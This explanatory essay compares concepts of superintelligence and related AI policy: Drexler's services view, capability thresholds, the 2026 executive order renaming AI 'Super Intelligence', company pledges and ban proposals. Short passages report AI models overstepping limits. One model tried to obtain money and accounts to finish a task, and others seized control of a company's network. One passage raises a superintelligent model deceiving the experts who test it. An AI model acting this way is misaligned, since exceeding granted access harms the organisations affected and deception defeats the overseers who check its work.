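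The AI of 2026 only partly fits Drexler's account. The translation of Bun resembles it in that separate agents had separate jobs, but they were all copies of one general model, whereas he expected specialised components. He also argued that general agents "offer no compelling value" over services, yet companies now sell general-purpose agents that work alone for hours. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists several questions he leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

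The models that broke into real companies are a more serious problem for his view. Their exercise was a limited task, the kind he considers relatively safe, but Claude Mythos 5 still tried to get money and accounts to complete it, which shows that a task can give a system reasons to do harm even if the task has an end point.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". This is good advice for designers, who can choose to build systems that way, but a less reliable description of what companies will build.

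### Transformative AI and powerful AI

"Transformative AI" describes AI by its effects. The term spread through the work of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, which used it for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It avoids the problem of ranking minds on one scale because it doesn't refer to minds. A cheap program that did routine office work no better than an average clerk could qualify by transforming the economy, while a brilliant mathematical AI that was never used outside the laboratory would not.

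The disadvantage is that people can recognise a revolution only once it is under way. In 1780 nobody could have tested a steam engine to find out whether it was transformative. The effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies adopt the technology, so a regulator can't determine them by examining a model before its release. And the term covers both good and bad outcomes, which makes it more useful for forecasting than for deciding what to prevent.

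In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he thought had attracted too much hype. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

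This is close to a superintelligence, but it is easier to discuss because it is a list whose items people can check one by one. Debating whether AI can work unsupervised for a week is more productive than debating whether it is "really" intelligent. The list also includes the number of copies, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. But "most relevant fields" is as vague as "virtually all domains", and it is unclear whether the name applies to a system that has only half the items. The phrase about geniuses also makes it easy to forget that a country has its own interests, which other countries might object to.

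### Power and control in place of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, would make power the central concept. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people a few thousand years ago, but better tools and institutions give them vastly more power. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore ask what people allow an AI to do, and how people can keep control through audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns.

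Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand mistakes and attacks, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A hospital with good backups recovers from an attack whether a teenager or an AI was responsible. They worry that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make a single failure disastrous.

The frame of AI as normal is strongest where people decide how much power a system has. For example, an AI that recommends loans can't approve them unless the bank connects it to the accounts. The frame is weaker where a system can use its abilities to gain power on its own. The OpenAI models that took over Zero Energy started with limited access and ended with control of the network. Calling AI normal can therefore hide a danger, although calling it superintelligent can also mislead by exaggerating one.

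### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Capability thresholds don't rely on the concept of general intelligence. A company or government lists specific abilities that could do great harm, tests for them, and requires precautions once a model has them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create new routes to severe harm, and precautions then begin during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

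Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions is not a problem for thresholds, since each threshold involves only one dimension. People who disagree about superintelligence can also agree that nobody should sell detailed help with causing a plague.

But a list protects only against what is on it, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability, since better instructions or tools might bring it out. Companies that write their own thresholds can also change them. Thresholds work badly for gradual harms, such as people losing influence over their institutions, because no single release would mark the change. The thresholds are also partly based on the concept they are supposed to replace, since OpenAI's list includes AI that improves itself largely because of an argument that goes back to Good.

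### The same decision under each concept

Suppose a company has a model that can take over most business networks for a few hundred dollars. It is average at other office work and remembers nothing from one week to the next. The company wants to sell access to anyone. The table shows how a government using each way of thinking would decide whether to allow the sale.

| Concept | What the government asks | Likely decision |
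|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Does it greatly exceed people in virtually all domains? | Allow it, but watch whether it helps to build a stronger successor |
| AI services | Is the task limited, and does it end? | Allow tests of a customer's own network, but not an open-ended agent |
| Transformative AI | Could it change the economy as much as industrialisation did? | Allow it and track its effects |
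| Powerful AI | Does it have everything on Amodei's list? | Allow it, since it lacks several items |
| Normal technology | Who gets access, and can others withstand an attack? | Let defenders use it first and pay for repairs |
| Capability thresholds | Has it crossed the line for cyberattacks? | Forbid general sale until safeguards prevent misuse |

For this model, the concepts of thresholds and normal technology lead to the most sensible answers. The question about superintelligence leads to one of the worst, because the model's weakness at office work is unrelated to the harm it could do.

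A different model would change the ranking. If the next one had no dangerous skills and always obeyed its owner, but did four-fifths of all office work for a tenth of the wages, it would pass every threshold test. A government that thought in terms of transformative AI would at least ask how to replace the taxes on those wages, and O'Sullivan would ask who had agreed to the change.

Suppose a company presents a model that outperforms every expert in every field and has passed all its safety tests. Thresholds would still require strict safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still limit the model's permissions. But the experts who designed the tests and judged the answers would be less capable than the model. The government would need to know whether those experts could have noticed if the model was deceiving them, and the concept of superintelligence makes that the first question to ask.

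## How do governments, companies and campaigners use the word?

Since September 2026 the American government has used "superintelligence" in a far broader sense than either the strict or the loose one. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants.

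### The same definition under a new name

The order borrows its definition of SI from the legal definition of AI. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that this means any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers the leading language models, but also systems that nobody would call superintelligent even in the loose sense, such as spam filters, film recommenders and programs that estimate train delays.

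Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces the statute's notes, which include a January 2025 order that used the same section of the law to define "artificial intelligence". The two terms therefore have the same legal meaning.

The new order opens by praising "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, for doing much more than imitating separate pieces of human intelligence. That fairly describes a model that settles open problems in mathematics. But the order's definition also covers every weaker system, so it applies a name chosen for the best models to all of them.

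The word used to distinguish a mind far beyond any human from existing AI. The official usage removes that distinction by applying "Super Intelligence" both to a spam filter and to a machine that outperformed every expert in every field. Before the order, an official's statement that a department had no plan for supervising super intelligence would have referred to a hypothetical machine. Now it could refer to software the department already uses, such as its spam filter.

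Several commentators have compared the order to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America. That change caused less confusion of this kind because "Gulf of America" was not already in use for a different gulf. "Superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One.

### Why Trump changed the name

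Trump objected to the word "artificial", which he said made the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, adds that politicians and technology companies fear public hostility to AI and data centres will slow the industry. A new name might bring fewer bad associations. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

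The evidence that people wanted the change is weak. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent were for "super intelligence". Voters could not choose to keep "artificial intelligence", and a president's online followers are not a representative sample of the country. A poll by the polling company YouGov in the week of the order included the old name. In that poll, 53 per cent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

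### The missing definition

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a proper legal definition of SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, the proposal must also cover possible changes to the definition of AI in existing laws and any further action the president should take.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by early December, and no news outlet seems to have reported whether Kratsios met the deadline. He could have submitted a draft privately. A news report of 6 December still gave the borrowed definition as the one in force.

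If Kratsios defines SI narrowly, as AI that far surpasses people, agencies will need another word for most of what they have called SI since September. A broad definition would make the new term add nothing to "AI". Wiley's lawyers expect him to build on his 23 September speech to the United Nations Security Council, which covered economic growth, model testing and the promotion of American technology. Those are all subjects of ordinary AI policy, so a broad definition looks more likely.

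### Who has adopted the new term

California immediately refused to change its terminology. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...".

Congress may also refuse to call AI "SI". On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from next year it would reserve the term for frontier language models that are close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it. This would restore something like the older meaning, though Lieu did not specify the bar or how close a model must come. It would also exclude a superintelligence that was not a language model, which Bostrom's definition would include.

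Federal agencies have mostly complied. *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, said it was updating its communications.

Federal agencies still use "AI", however, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a *Newsweek* report of 6 December. A State Department web page describes Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names,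 including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

The term also appears in the name of a US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Readers could easily mistake it for an espionage unit because Clayton, as director of national intelligence, oversees the country's spy agencies. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the force's job as reconciling fiercely divided Cabinet factions, a job that would be the same if the technology had another name.

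Having two words for one thing causes trouble for lawyers. A company might, for example, sell a federal agency a program for sorting job applications. The agency may call the program SI in its request for bids, while state law, the company's insurance policy and its testing rules use "AI". An employee who searches the company's contracts for "AI" could then miss the federal one. Dickey warns that the two words may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational one.

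Outside the government, the older meaning is still used. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The next day Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), about experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. That prediction makes sense only in the older meaning, since the order's definition covers AI already in use, such as email filters.

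### What companies promise

Companies used the word for years before Trump did. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an essay on the governance of superintelligence, which they described as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects.

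Two months later OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. That programme produced the experiments with weak teachers and strong students. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year plan. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI, to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". OpenAI had introduced the word to the public to describe a danger that needed inspectors, and within two years it was also using the word to describe what it wanted to build.

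The other companies put an adjective before the word. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He said it would help people achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends, probably through glasses that can see what the wearer sees. He contrasted this with companies that he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

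An assistant that remembered birthdays and gave tactful advice could fulfil much of the promise of personal superintelligence without outperforming any expert. If a tenant and a landlord each had a superintelligence in the strict sense, both would bargain through a negotiator far better than any human, so neither would gain much over the other. Both would also have to trust a system whose work they could not check.

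Microsoft uses the term "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, introduced in November 2025. He described it as very advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". It would tend to specialise in one domain and operate within limits. His best example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20 per cent for a group of doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which they would use for a real patient.

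A machine that only diagnoses illnesses would be a narrow system by Bostrom's definition, even if the comparison had been fairer. Microsoft's plan is closer to Drexler's services than to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The plan may well be sensible, partly because it leaves out the generality that made superintelligence alarming, but "superintelligence" is the wrong name for a system without that generality.

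Safe Superintelligence uses the word more strictly. Sutskever founded the company with two partners in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It would sell nothing before then, so that it could work on safety without having to compete in the market. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever was less sure about this plan and saw a case for letting the world get used to powerful AI gradually. He also described superintelligence as a mind that could learn any job very quickly, rather than one that already knows how to do every job. Such a mind might at first do worse than most professionals, so it would not yet be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

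The adjectives "personal", "humanist" and "safe" describe whom the machine would serve and whether it would do harm. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, high intelligence guarantees none of these qualities, so a company that uses one of these adjectives is promising to solve the problem that researchers coined the concept to study. Customers have no way to test whether a machine far more intelligent than they are is humanist, and at present the company has none either. Critics who say that talk of superintelligence serves the companies usually mean the warnings about it, but these reassuring adjectives serve the companies more directly.

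Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of Trump's order. Lawler noticed that some executives at the event kept saying "AI", while Elon Musk of xAI caught himself and switched to "SI". Some company representatives told him privately that they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, and others did not expect the term to spread further.

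### Proposals to ban it

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

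The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, went into more detail in a draft treaty the same autumn. Under the treaty, countries would agree to inspections and to limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train AI.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that industry and government figures were already calling for a pause on the most advanced work. Sanders wanted the subject raised in the election campaign, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him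 as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now". In early December he declared AI a national emergency and again urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Suppose a ban is in force and an inspector visits a data centre where a company is three weeks into training a new model. The table shows how much each wording would help her decide whether the company is breaking the law.

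| Source | Wording | Could the inspector apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes, but nearly every AI system would qualify |
| Lieu | "close to, or has reached, the high bar" | Not until someone sets the bar |
| Microsoft | AI that will "always work for" people | No, since it describes an intention |
| 2025 statement | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Only for a finished system, and only with an agreed list of tasks |
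| MIRI's definition | AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | No, because there is no safe way to test it |
| MIRI's training limit | More than 10²⁴ calculations in training | Yes, with access to the chips and their records |

The 2025 statement has the same meaning as Bostrom's definition and the same weakness as a test. The inspector could examine the half-trained model, but it would improve by the end of training, and the company could then make it more capable by giving it tools. She could instead try to judge the company by its aims, since several companies have announced that they are building superintelligence. But the main effect of a ban that relied on such announcements would be that companies stopped making them.

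These are reasons to write a more detailed law, but they do little to undermine the statement, which was meant to show how many people want a ban. It could hardly have attracted both Bannon and Prince Harry with pages of technical thresholds. Its conditions for lifting the ban are just as vague, though. Signatories who think a consensus means 60 per cent of scientists have agreed to a rather different policy from those who think it means 95 per cent.

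MIRI's draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to find out how many chips a company has and how long it has run them, not whether its model could destroy humanity. Similarly, speed limits are meant to prevent deaths, but police enforce them by measuring speed.

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would therefore manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Someone with a few chips could hardly break that limit, so inspectors could concentrate on larger sites, which use so much electricity that they are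 hard to hide.

MIRI's draft would ban much more than superintelligence. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the limit, and GPT-4 fell far short of AGI on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after four years a legal training run could achieve what once took 81 times as much. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient methods and allows the limits to be lowered. Inspectors would find the research restrictions much harder to enforce than the computing limit, because a new algorithm can be short enough to write on a whiteboard.

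MIRI would accept these drawbacks because it thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A government that considers the danger real but unlikely could use the same method with a higher limit. In both cases, superintelligence is the reason for the law, and inspectors enforce it by checking something they can count.

The executive order complicates a ban politically more than legally. A statute can define its own terms, so a court would not confuse a ban on superintelligence with a ban on ordinary software such as spam filters. Voters might confuse them, because in the same week in September the president celebrated "super intelligence" and a senator proposed to outlaw "artificial superintelligence". Trump himself sometimes uses the term in a sense closer to its older meaning. On 4 December he praised the new term as more accurate, then added that the technology might sometimes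 be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to do this and think it should in many cases. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

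Wang urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without any constraint, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which is clearly the strict sense of the word. If people could not control such a machine, giving one to everybody would not help, so his warning conflicts with Meta's own promise of "personal superintelligence" unless Meta means something much weaker by the phrase.

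Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's denial and the Axios report can both be accurate, because he was describing his own view and most of the controversy was about what some of his employees believe. Everyone involved had a commercial reason to sound protective of humanity, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of the companies would do with a superintelligence.

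Amodei's distinction is sound at the extremes. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every time it brakes, but people still set the speed limit and can take the car off the road. Many decisions fall between driving a car and governing a country. An AI that chose which patients received a donated liver would be completing a task but also deciding who lived. Doctors could keep the right to overrule it, but they would find it hard to tell when to do so if it were much better than they were at predicting who would survive.
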